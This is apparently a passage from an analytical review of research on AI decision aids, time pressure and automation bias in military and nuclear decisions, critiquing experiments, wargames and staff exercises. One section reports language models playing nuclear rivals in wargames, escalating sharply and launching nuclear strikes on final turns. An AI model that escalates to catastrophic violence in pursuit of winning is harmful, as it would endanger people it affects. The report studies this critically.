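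The finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time needs even more caution. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is good. They count 229 such rejections in the cadets' 516 rounds. But the AI should have been right in only about half of those rounds, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. They can hardly have started with the wrong answer that often, since they got 77% right in practice. The count probably includes many rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and had nothing to change.

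The comparison between cadets and civilians also illustrates how the same limit can produce different amounts of time pressure. Cadets got 77% right in the untimed practice rounds, against 52% for the civilians. Ten seconds may be enough for someone who knows which features to look for but far too short for someone still working out the guide. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. It's also possible that more of the cadets had finished identifying the aircraft before time ran out, and so had a firm answer to defend.

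The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which is some evidence against this explanation. But those scores measure accuracy without a time limit, and of two people with the same score, one could need three seconds and the other thirty. Response times for the first identification would help to separate skill from speed, but Kahn and colleagues report only the median time for the whole survey, 12 minutes, which includes the background questions. Training is also not the only difference between the two groups, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and came from nine countries.

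### Brief evidence, unlimited decisions

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) limited how long participants could view the evidence but not how long they could take to decide. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw a series of eight aerial images at each of 12 destinations. Each image appeared for 650 milliseconds, so the series lasted 5.2 seconds. A symbol on each image marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The image stayed on the screen while they deliberated.

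After the participant gave a first answer, a robot gave its opinion. The participant could then keep or reverse the first answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 students, and in 67.3% of cases in the second, which had 423 people online. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. People were less willing to reverse when they had first identified the target as civilian, which is mildly reassuring about the risk of false alarms.

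These reversal rates are higher than the roughly 45% in the aircraft survey, which limited the time for a first answer. The tasks are too different for the gap to mean much, and a talking robot may be more persuasive than a line of text. But Holbrook and colleagues found that people who could take as long as they liked over their own judgement still relied heavily on a worthless machine, so such reliance evidently doesn't require a deadline for deciding.

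These results also do not show that extra time is useless, because once the symbols had disappeared, participants could search their memories but not check any evidence. Those who reversed their answers had been less sure of them at first, with an average confidence of about 49 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 66 among those who kept theirs. Burga's participants, by contrast, could consult all 25 indicators on which the aid's assessment was supposedly based. If more time improves decisions in any of these experiments, it is most likely to do so in Burga's.

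Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate consciously before they see the machine's recommendation. But their participants had already answered, with no time limit, before the robot gave its answer, and most still changed their answers when the robot's differed. A required pause might help more when people have evidence to work through.

A longer limit might also have more effect when evidence is still coming in, as the radar reports are in Blair's sequence. Participants in all these experiments had all the information they would get, apart from the advice, before they made their first judgement, so a longer limit could only have given them more time to think. A president given more time could also receive another sensor report.

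## Wargames, staff exercises and field reports

In a wargame, players take the roles of officials in an invented conflict, confer, decide what to do and then hear what happened next. Unlike people who sit alone at a screen, they can argue with an adviser or receive a second report that contradicts the first. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network (ELN), Rautenbach (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. He writes that it shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

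Rautenbach wants researchers to run more experimental wargames, in which many groups play the same simplified crisis with one feature changed, such as whether they have AI decision support. He also suspects that having less time to decide magnifies the biases that push people towards aggression. A game could test the effects of AI support and time pressure by giving some teams an aid and some teams less time.

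### Game time and real time

Time is harder to define in a game than in a survey because the organisers decide how many moves the players make, how much time passes in the story between moves, and how many real minutes the players get for each move. Only the real minutes limit how long the players can deliberate.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, describe a game with two moves. Three days pass in the story between the first and the second, and players plan for the week ahead. Suppose that a team talked for 45 minutes before its first move (an invented figure, since the paper doesn't give the real one). Dividing one time by the other gives an exchange rate:

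**72 hours of game time / 0.75 hours of real time = 96**

At that rate, an hour in the room represents four days in the story, and the seven minutes that Blair's timeline leaves a president would become about four seconds of play. The result is absurd because the players spent 45 minutes on a decision and the story then skipped ahead three days. If the organisers had made the gap six days, the rate would have doubled with no change in how long the players deliberated.

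To judge time pressure, a reader needs to know the minutes per move. The number of moves isn't enough either, since two moves of two hours each give players more time than ten moves of ten minutes each.

### Crisis games with national security experts

Lamparth and colleagues describe a game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played deputy cabinet officials advising the president. In the scenario, set in 2026, small Chinese militia vessels crowded an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. For the first move, each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled defence system on the ships. Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and others read 95–99%. The briefings also differed in how well they said the crews had trained with the system.

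By the second move, the system had opened fire on the militia and caused heavy casualties. Some teams then learned that China was claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while others learned that it was calling for calm. China's posture changed what the teams recommended, but the AI's accuracy and the crews' training had no statistically significant effect.

That null result is weaker than it sounds. With 24 teams told of high accuracy and 24 told of low accuracy, a choice that about half of them make has a standard error of

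**√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.144**

or 14 percentage points. Accuracy would have had to shift such a choice by about 29 points to count as significant, so the game could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the scenario, the ships' crews cannot respond quickly enough to the threats around them, and according to the briefing, the AI system fights 25–30% more effectively when it fires without waiting for a person. Only the crews face this time pressure, because the players were deciding in advance whether the system would be allowed to fire within seconds. Lamparth and colleagues do not report how many minutes the players had for each move or analyse how long the teams took.

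With 48 teams, varying the time limit could also have revealed only a very large effect. But recording when each team started and finished would have shown whether teams with the more accurate system decided sooner. They might have done so even if they reached the same decision as the other teams.

*Algorithmic Stability* reports two smaller exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, represented a fictional nuclear power called Green. Its nuclear rival, Purple, was threatening Green's ally. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups in separate rooms. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while the other learned that this was unknown.

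Over three rounds, the crisis grew from a maritime dispute to limited missile strikes and then to large conventional attacks, including some on Green's early-warning radars. The two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they first responded, which parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the third round, players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose more aggressive conventional strikes.

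This single significant difference comes from very few group discussions. Players in the same room discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have changed everyone's answers. If each exercise used two rooms, there were only four discussions, and a statistical test that treats the 29 players as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence.

The CSIS games did not vary speed between groups, even though CSIS introduces them by asking what the Cuban Missile Crisis would look like "at machine speed". The published description does not give the length of each round. It also does not mention any change in the players' time after Purple struck the radars, although in a real war that loss could greatly reduce Green's warning.

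Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed confusing the systems that advised its leaders, partly to slow the crisis down and give people a chance to respond, while those who did not know were willing to slow their own operations to leave room for diplomacy. But the organisers had scripted Purple's escalation from the start, so no choice the players made could postpone the next attack. Their discussions are decent evidence that experienced people want more time in a crisis, although the game did not show how they would use it.

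### The same crisis three times

The ELN's own simulation put AI closer to the decision-makers. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked in groups through a computer simulation of a nuclear crisis. The simulation included dashboards with probability estimates, warnings and predictions.

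Every group played the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI-based warnings, which marked where bias might affect the group's judgement but did not recommend a decision.

Pogrebna and Paul say that the first round represented decisions under "uncertainty and time pressure", but they report no round lengths, time limits or decision times. Even if they had timed the rounds, the fixed order would have made the times hard to interpret. By the third round everyone had played the crisis twice, so they might have decided faster because they knew the story. They might also have decided more slowly, either because the bias warnings had made them think or because they had more text to read.

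Mixing the order would not fully solve this, because people who have just read a warning about overconfidence will still remember it in the next round. It would be better to give the warnings to some groups and not others. That comparison would be worth making because an aid that prompts people to question their assumptions is one of the few kinds of AI designed to lengthen deliberation.

The workshop's main findings come from what participants said afterwards. They reported trusting AI output when it supported what they already believed and tending to set it aside when it did not. If leaders behave the same way, AI output that supports their views could end a discussion early, and output that contradicts them might fail to prolong it. Participants also thought the timing of an AI system's messages could set the rhythm of a group's discussion, whatever the messages contained.

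They also described how hard it is to reopen a question once a group has a provisional consensus. A recording of a meeting could show when the group stopped weighing alternatives, which the meeting's length alone could not. These ideas are useful for designing an experiment, but they are weak evidence because Pogrebna and Paul don't report how often any of this occurred, and much of the discussion was about how real leaders might behave.

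None of these games compared players who had an AI decision aid with otherwise identical players who did not. CSIS varied what players knew about an enemy's AI, Lamparth and colleagues varied the quality of an AI weapon, and the ELN workshop changed several things from one round to the next. Judging by the published descriptions, none varied how many real minutes players had for each move.

### Language models and the last turn

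One recent set of games did include deadlines, but its players were language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In 12 of the 21 games, the scenario set a final turn, from about the fifth to about the twentieth. The other nine had no stated deadline and stopped at 40 turns if neither side had won.

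Games with a known last turn went differently from open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight deadline games. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175, around the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, past the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six deadline games. A nuclear strike on the last turn decided two games.

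The deadline games were also shorter, averaging 11.1 turns compared with 21.6, partly because a game that must stop at turn 12 can't run to turn 20. There were also few games. If the deadline made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances, a split as lopsided as none out of four and six out of eight would still occur about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 also played Gemini, the weakest model overall, more often in the deadline games than in the open-ended ones.

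A bigger difficulty is that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in their storylines. They included a regime fighting for survival and two powers that each feared a first strike, and either situation might provoke escalation without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but he thinks the deadline is the likelier explanation because each model behaved so consistently across scenarios.

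Even if he is right, the result would not be evidence about human deliberation, because a turn is not a length of time. On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation, then a forecast of its opponent's next move, and then its decision. The deadline limited how many decisions a model could make but did not change the procedure for making each one.

The paper compares the models' reasoning with the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban Missile Crisis. The models produced about 780,000 words over 329 turns, while the advisers produced 260,000 words in 43 hours, or about 100 words a minute. At that pace, people would need more than 20 minutes to say the reasoning for an average turn aloud, on the last turn as much as on the first.

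In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias its assessment towards the worst case. A model can write sensibly about time pressure without having any less opportunity to reason, so this statement does not establish that GPT-5.2 was under stress.

Knowing which turn is last changes the value of waiting. A player who is losing on the final turn has nothing to gain by holding back, even with a week to think about each move. In a real warning crisis, decision-makers have little time and also face their last chance to launch the silo missiles. If an experiment gave people a short countdown, researchers might therefore mistake some last-chance reasoning for haste. They could separate the two by telling some human players which turn is last while giving them unlimited time to play it.

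Lamparth and colleagues also ran their Taiwan game with language models, and in those runs they varied something resembling deliberation. The models either answered directly or first wrote a discussion among the players, in instalments of about 350 words. With more discussion, the models chose more actions and more aggressive ones. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought their aggression closer to that of the human teams.

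The simulated players mostly made one short statement each and rarely disagreed, whereas the human teams had real discussions. Making the simulated dialogue longer adds text without adding much checking or comparison of options, so we can't conclude from it that long meetings make officials belligerent. We could have learned something about deliberation from the human teams' discussions, but the paper does not report how long they were.

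### Who timed the staff work

Military staffs measure, or at least report, real minutes. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes an exercise on 12 November 2025 in which 32 officers used a language model to test plans for a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. In each turn, the staff entered their forces' actions, the model worked out the enemy's response and the losses on both sides, and the officers checked the result. The article also mentions the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints (DASH). Kahn and colleagues repeat two claims, both from other publications, about the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to identify targets.

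| Work | Reported speed | Comparison | Source of the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army staff college, 2025 | Nine turns by two groups in under three hours | Parallel teams without AI, which finished one or two turns each | Instructors and students at the college; no timing method given |
| Air Force DASH | Working out the results of moves took minutes instead of hours | None described | One sentence in the staff-college article |
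| Maven, before 2026 | Accurate targeting 100 times faster, with 20 people | A targeting cell in the Iraq war with over 2,000 support staff | Second-hand, from a 2024 publication |
| Maven, Iran war, 2026 | Information reached senior commanders in minutes | The "hours or days" it used to take | Second-hand, from a 2026 report |

The staff-college exercise has the best comparison, since parallel teams worked without the model in the same period. But comparing nine turns with two exaggerates the gap, because nine is the total for two groups, an average of 4.5 each, while the figure for the unaided teams is per team. On average, a group with AI completed between 2.25 and 4.5 times as many turns as a team without it. The article's claim that throughput rose by a factor of five seems to be based on comparing the two groups' combined total with a single team's.

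The article also concludes that nine turns became the equivalent of 900, because the model ran hundreds of random repetitions within each turn. This repeats the exchange-rate mistake, since the officers considered only nine situations, each with a spread of possible results.

It's also unclear how similar the groups were, because the article does not report that the college assigned officers to them at random. The three hours exclude the two hours of training that the students with AI had on how to instruct the model, as well as their instructors' preparation during the week before. Two members of the college's staff and four students wrote the article, and they recommend making such wargames standard at the college from the 2026–2027 academic year. They were well placed to see what happened, but may not have been neutral in reporting how long it took.

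The most informative measure of deliberation is how long the officers spent checking the model's output together. After each turn, they met for 60 to 90 seconds to check it. The output was typically 800–1,200 words long, which takes three to five minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The officers may have read it as it appeared or divided it among themselves, and they did catch errors, such as an underestimate of how many missiles the enemy could fire at once. But the joint check took up at most a tenth of each turn, which lasted 15 to 25 minutes.

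The aid evidently also helped them notice things. In the sixth turn it identified a fuel shortage that the officers planning supplies had missed. According to Small Wars Journal, the groups with AI found 40% more risks and alternative developments than the others, though the article doesn't explain who counted them or how. If the figure is right and the counts are comparable, the groups with AI still found fewer of these per turn, because they played at least 2.25 times as many turns on average.

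The DASH claim adds little to this because it concerns adjudication, the umpire's job of deciding what happens after each move. Faster adjudication gives players more time only if the organisers allow it. The article also does not report how many trials there were or who timed them.

With Maven, the first figure may not be a saving of time. A staff of 20 doing the work of 2,000 is a hundredfold saving in people, and the reported saving in time is also hundredfold. The match could be a coincidence, but someone may have converted one figure into the other. The comparison also spans two decades of changes in sensors and communications, so AI can't account for the whole saving.

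### What commanders did with the time saved

All of these figures measure the production of a tested plan, a list of targets or an assessment for a commander. They don't include how long the commander then spent on the result.

There are some hints about how people used the saved time. At the staff college, the officers used it to play more turns. In the Iran war, Kahn and colleagues write, AI decision aids were a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. In both cases, people seem to have used at least some of the saved time to do more, which fits the worry that organisations will fill any time a machine saves. This doesn't necessarily apply to a president judging a single warning, who has no further cases to move on to as a targeting staff does.

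The Gaza account of 20 seconds per target may be wrong. Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. They attribute the way Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the problem lay in a rule commanders had set beforehand, and more time on each target might have changed little.

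People acting in haste sometimes overrule the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and trusted their own mistaken judgement. There is no way to test whether the crew would have believed the system if they had had a few more minutes.

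## Military decision tasks that vary the time limit

In the laboratory, researchers can have people make the same kind of quick military decision many times under different time limits. These limits are seconds long, so applying the results to a president who has minutes to decide requires some justification.

### A battlefield aid that sped up decisions

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an early experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. The other versions recommended pairings, showing a ranked list of all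 the options, the best three or only the best one. The advice was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

When the aid was right, it made decisions more accurate, and the versions that made recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with every version that made recommendations, but not with the plain list. Accuracy fell more with the 80% aid than with the 60% aid, probably because people had less reason to doubt the 80% aid.

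These results partly support both sides of the nuclear dispute, since the aid saved time but also led people into errors. But as Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe it, the experiment varied the kind of aid and its reliability, not the time limit. They give neither the limit nor the decision times in seconds.

A later version of the task had a known limit of 10 seconds per decision. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave it to 100 young adults in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. The aid recommended one pairing, and participants could click a button to see the distances it was based on. They did 50 trials without an aid, 50 with an aid that was always right and 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time.

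Hardly anyone clicked the button to check the aid's advice while it was always right, although participants knew that the aid might make mistakes. In the last 200 trials, they still seldom checked correct advice but checked wrong advice more often. Since nobody told them which recommendations were wrong, they had probably noticed something odd on the map before they clicked. A shorter limit might leave no time to notice it, but the experiment couldn't test this because everyone had the same 10-second limit.

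In this task, accuracy with wrong advice was far below accuracy with correct advice but only slightly below accuracy with no advice. The researchers selected two groups of 50 people with different variants of a gene that affects dopamine levels. In one group, accuracy fell from 90.6% with correct advice to 75.4% with wrong advice, and in the other from 90.8% to 86.5%. Averaged over both groups, accuracy with wrong advice was 81%, about two points below the 83% people achieved without advice. But the unaided trials came first, when participants had less practice, so wrong advice probably lowered accuracy by more than two points.

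### Drone operators with 15 or 4 seconds

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) varied the time limit in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies.

There were three kinds of trial. In "attack" trials, enemies were present and an attack put no civilians or infrastructure at risk. In "no-attack" trials, either there were no enemies or the risk to civilians and infrastructure outweighed the military benefit. In "moral" trials, an attack offered a military advantage but carried a high risk of harm to civilians or infrastructure, and holding fire could also endanger allied troops.

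Each participant faced 60 trials of each kind, half with a 15-second limit and half with a 4-second limit. If they ran out of time, the next trial began. They made some decisions alone and others with an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario but before they decided. After each decision, they saw its outcome, good or bad, and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

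In this experiment, unlike in the aircraft survey, the same people made the same kinds of decision under both time limits, with and without a machine's advice. The comparison could have shown whether officers follow an AI more readily when they are rushed.

The published results don't show this. The only effect that Salatino and colleagues report on attack rates is that of the kind of trial: participants attacked in 95.8% of attack trials, 1.8% of no-attack trials and 60.3% of moral trials. Time and AI had significant effects only on how responsible people felt:

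| Comparison | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds, then 4 seconds, all trials | 73.26 | 70.82 | −2.44 |
| 15 seconds, then 4 seconds, moral trials | 73.82 | 70.28 | −3.54 |
| Without AI, then with AI | 75.22 | 69.11 | −6.11 |

Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under the 4-second limit as support for the idea that time pressure increases mental load and may lead people to rely too much on automation. This doesn't follow, because the 2.44-point fall is an average over trials with and without AI, and participants had no automation to rely on in the trials without it. If reliance explained the fall, it should have been larger when the AI was present. Their analysis included both the time limit and the presence of AI, but they report no such difference.

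A simpler explanation is that people may feel less responsible for a choice when they have only four seconds to make it, whether or not a machine advised them. The drop in felt responsibility was also very small, about 1% of the 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible.

Attack rates can't reveal how much people relied on the AI either, at least without knowing what it recommended. Suppose that a participant adopts the AI's answer in a share *r* of trials and makes up their own mind in the rest. If the AI recommends attacking in a share *a* of trials, and the participant would attack in a share *b* when deciding alone, then

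**attack rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b**

If *a* and *b* are both 60%, the attack rate is 60% for any value of *r*. Participants could have ignored the AI completely with 15 seconds and followed it completely with 4 seconds, and the attack rate would still have been 60%. Finding *r* requires knowing how often participants agreed with the recommendation under each time limit. The paper doesn't report this, or how often the AI was wrong.

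Even with those figures, researchers couldn't calculate an over-reliance rate for the moral trials, because those trials were meant to have no clearly right answer. The other two kinds of trial had right answers, but participants chose correctly in at least 95% of them, so there were few errors for a shorter limit to affect.

Missed trials also make the results harder to interpret. An operator who ran out of time launched no attack, but the paper doesn't report how many trials ended this way or whether they counted as decisions to hold fire. If they did, the results would record slow responses as restraint. If the researchers excluded them, the 4-second results cover only decisions that people could make in that time. The paper doesn't report response times, which would have helped clarify this.

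Some of the 36 participants also seem to be missing from the analysis. In this kind of test, dividing the second published degrees of freedom by the first gives the number of people minus one. For attack rates, 27.68 / 1.02 ≈ 27, which implies about 28 people. For responsibility, the figure is 34 people. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the missing participants were those who most often ran out of time, the attack rates describe only the people who coped with the time limit.

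So the study doesn't show whether time pressure made these officers rely more on AI. Someone reading only the abstract could easily think it did, because the abstract ends with the prediction that time pressure would increase over-reliance and gives no results.

### Choosing vehicles in 25 or 12 seconds

The evidence is better on whether less time makes people worse at judging a machine's advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best unmanned vehicle for a mission. An aid called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles as Plan A, and participants either accepted it or chose Plan B.

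In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants choose between vehicles based on how quickly each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. They also have to consider how much each factor matters for the mission, and whether something along the route, such as rain, changes the figures.

With the shorter limit, people were less accurate at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and they reported a higher workload. Salatino and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, add that participants detected fewer of the aid's errors. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size or the number of participants. Later experiments with this task used students. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, for example, tested 131 undergraduates.

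The result suggests that extra time can help people catch a machine's mistakes. But people who catch fewer mistakes don't necessarily defer to it more. The next table uses invented figures for an aid that is right 80% of the time.

| Condition | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accepts advice overall | Decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 90% | 30% | 78% | 86% |
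| 12 seconds, more confused | 80% | 40% | 72% | 76% |
| 12 seconds, more deferential | 92% | 60% | 86% | 82% |

In both 12-second cases, people miss more of the aid's errors and make worse decisions. But the confused group accepts less advice than before, while the deferential group accepts more. Only the deferential group shows the automation bias that critics of AI in nuclear warning expect. To tell the cases apart, a reader needs separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice.

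It's also not quite clear what the experiment varied. According to the abstract, participants decided "after" 25 or 12 seconds, whereas Salatino and colleagues describe these as time limits. If participants had to wait until the end of the period, the experiment controlled the time they used as well as the time available. It would then show the effect of making people spend longer on a decision, rather than allowing them to.

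Tatasciore and Loft also tested whether more transparency would help. In later versions of the task, the more transparent display shows how the aid calculated each vehicle's scores, so a participant can see that the calculation left out the rain. In the time-pressure experiment, greater transparency made people use the advice more accurately overall and trust the aid more. It did not offset the effect of the shorter time limit, which is unsurprising because people need time to read an explanation.

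According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the gain from transparency in that experiment came more from people accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and people became more willing to agree with the aid in general.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found the same pattern when they pooled six experiments from their group. With more transparency, participants were better at accepting correct advice but not at rejecting wrong advice, and their correct decisions were faster. If this applied to nuclear warning, showing leaders the AI's reasoning might help them accept a true alarm sooner without making them better at rejecting a false one.

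### From seconds to minutes

The next table compares the extra time in the two experiments with the three minutes that an instant first assessment would add to Blair's timeline.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Extra time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues | 4 seconds | 15 seconds | 11 seconds | 275% |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 seconds | 25 seconds | 13 seconds | 108% |
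| Blair's timeline with an instant first assessment | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 43% |

The president would gain much less time than the participants did in proportion, but about 14 times as much in absolute terms as the larger of the two experimental gains. Which comparison matters depends on what the person would do with the extra time.

A shortage of time could reduce checking at either scale, because any check takes time. In the battlefield task a check took a click and a glance, while in a warning crisis it might mean telephoning a radar station and waiting for an answer. If checks follow one another and each takes *c* minutes, then in *T* minutes a leader can complete

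**number of checks = T / c, rounded down**

If a check takes four minutes, a president can complete one in seven minutes and two in ten. If it takes six, the president can complete only one in either case. Extra time could therefore help in a few large steps, each when there is enough time for another check, rather than smoothly, as one might expect from a few more seconds at a screen.

People also don't always make the checks they have time for. In the two experiments by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, students had up to 24 or 30 seconds per decision and could ask for the more transparent display. They did so in only 39% and 43% of missions, although asking caused no delay. In the first experiment, they asked no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus, though a president would have far stronger reasons to look closely than a student protecting a bonus.

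The tendency to accept a suggested answer could also carry over from time limits of seconds to limits of minutes. The abstract of *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it would have.

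This result and Tatasciore and Loft's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Following an aid without thinking is usually a good strategy if the aid is nearly always right, and haste may even improve the results, but the same strategy leads to more mistakes with a less reliable aid. In nuclear warning, haste could be dangerous even with an aid that is nearly always right because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, its record doesn't guarantee that a particular alarm is correct.

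Either mechanism may not carry over to a president's decision in a crisis, because the participants repeated their tasks many times. They made 180 decisions in the drone experiment and 300 in the 2012 battlefield experiment, so they could form habits and, in some tasks, learn how often the aid was wrong. A president would probably face such a decision once, which makes lazy acceptance less likely but also gives the president no practice in noticing when the aid fails.

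Participants in these tasks decided alone, without the consultation that is part of a real decision, so the results can't show how a shortage of time affects it. In a hurried conference, the one adviser who doubts the alarm might go unheard, or might stop a mistake that a president would have made alone. An overview by Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, treats the effects of time on individuals, such as time pressure and stress, separately from its effects on teamwork.

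Participants couldn't ask for new evidence either, so they never had to choose between acting now and waiting for a report that might arrive too late. The button in the battlefield task and the transparent display in the vehicle task gave them more information about the current recommendation, but not another sensor reading.

The most serious gap is that delay isn't an option. In the drone task, running out of time just brought up the next trial. A president can choose to let the deadline for launching on warning pass, and that choice has both drawbacks and benefits. The worry about compression is largely that AI will make leaders act when they could have waited, and a task that rewards only prompt answers can't test that.

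Researchers could easily add this choice to a simulated warning task. Participants would have either seven or ten minutes and could order a second sensor reading that takes four minutes to arrive, at the risk of losing some of their missiles while they wait. Half would receive an AI assessment, which would sometimes be wrong. They should see it before making their own judgement, as a president would, because the order of advice and judgement can change the effect of a time limit. If participants with the AI ordered the second reading less often than those without it, even when they had ten minutes, the longer limit would not have protected their deliberation.

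## Civilian experiments that vary the time limit

Researchers outside the military have varied time limits with larger groups, and several have also varied whether the machine's advice comes before or after a person's own judgement. Their tasks range from X-raying luggage to treating imaginary aliens. Some experiments allow about a minute per decision, which is long enough to check a machine's reasoning step by step. In several of them, people could still answer after the time ran out.

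### Sick aliens and a 60-second timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people recruited online to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules for treatment. One alien's symptoms included migraine, thirst, bloating and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog meant low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. The best medicine scored 1, a second one that treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and any other scored 0.

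The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so a person who always followed it would score 0.70 on average. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules. Some participants had no AI, some saw its advice before answering, and some answered before seeing its advice. A mixed group got all three arrangements in random order.

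In the timed conditions, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, and people in the answer-first arrangement got another 20 seconds to reconsider. The numbers turned orange, then red at zero, and then went negative. The 60 seconds were only a suggestion, so nobody had to stop at zero. A second clock showed the time left in the whole session.

All 159 participants in the first experiment worked both with and without timers, which appeared in every other five-minute shift. When the advice came first, the over-reliance rate was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Participants who had worked a timed shift kept answering quickly after the timers disappeared, so many of the untimed answers came from people who were already used to hurrying.

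For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited 316 people and gave each of them one 20-minute session, either with timers or without. Comparing the two experiments gives a rough idea of how much carry-over had reduced the measured effect of the timers. When advice came first, people with timers took about the same time per puzzle in both experiments (39 and 41 seconds), while people without timers took 48 seconds in the first and 76 in the second. The timers therefore appeared to shorten the time per puzzle by 9 seconds when people experienced both conditions and by 35 seconds when they experienced only one. Some of that gap may come from the shorter shifts or from chance differences between the samples.

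Carry-over can make a time limit's effect look smaller than it is in any experiment that gives each person both limits, including the one by Salatino and colleagues with Belgian officers. It may also matter for crisis planning, because leaders and staff who always rehearse against a short deadline might keep to the pace they have learned even if a faster assessment gave them more time. A few minutes of puzzles can't establish that, but a command could test it in its own exercises.

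### What the timer changed

The table shows the main results of the second experiment, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure | Timer | No AI | Advice-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle | No | 86 (12) | 76 (6) | 79 (5) |
| Seconds per puzzle | Yes | 44 (4) | 41 (2) | 55 (3) |
| Average score | No | 0.66 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.02) |
| Average score | Yes | 0.51 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.01) | 0.76 (0.02) |
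| Over-reliance rate | No | n/a | 0.41 (0.04) | 0.36 (0.04) |
| Over-reliance rate | Yes | n/a | 0.59 (0.04) | 0.44 (0.05) |

Everyone sped up under the timer, but the aid itself saved little or no time. Compared with working alone under the timer, the differences were:

**answer-first: 55 − 44 = 11 seconds longer, standard error √(3² + 4²) = 5**

**advice-first: 41 − 44 = 3 seconds shorter, standard error √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5**

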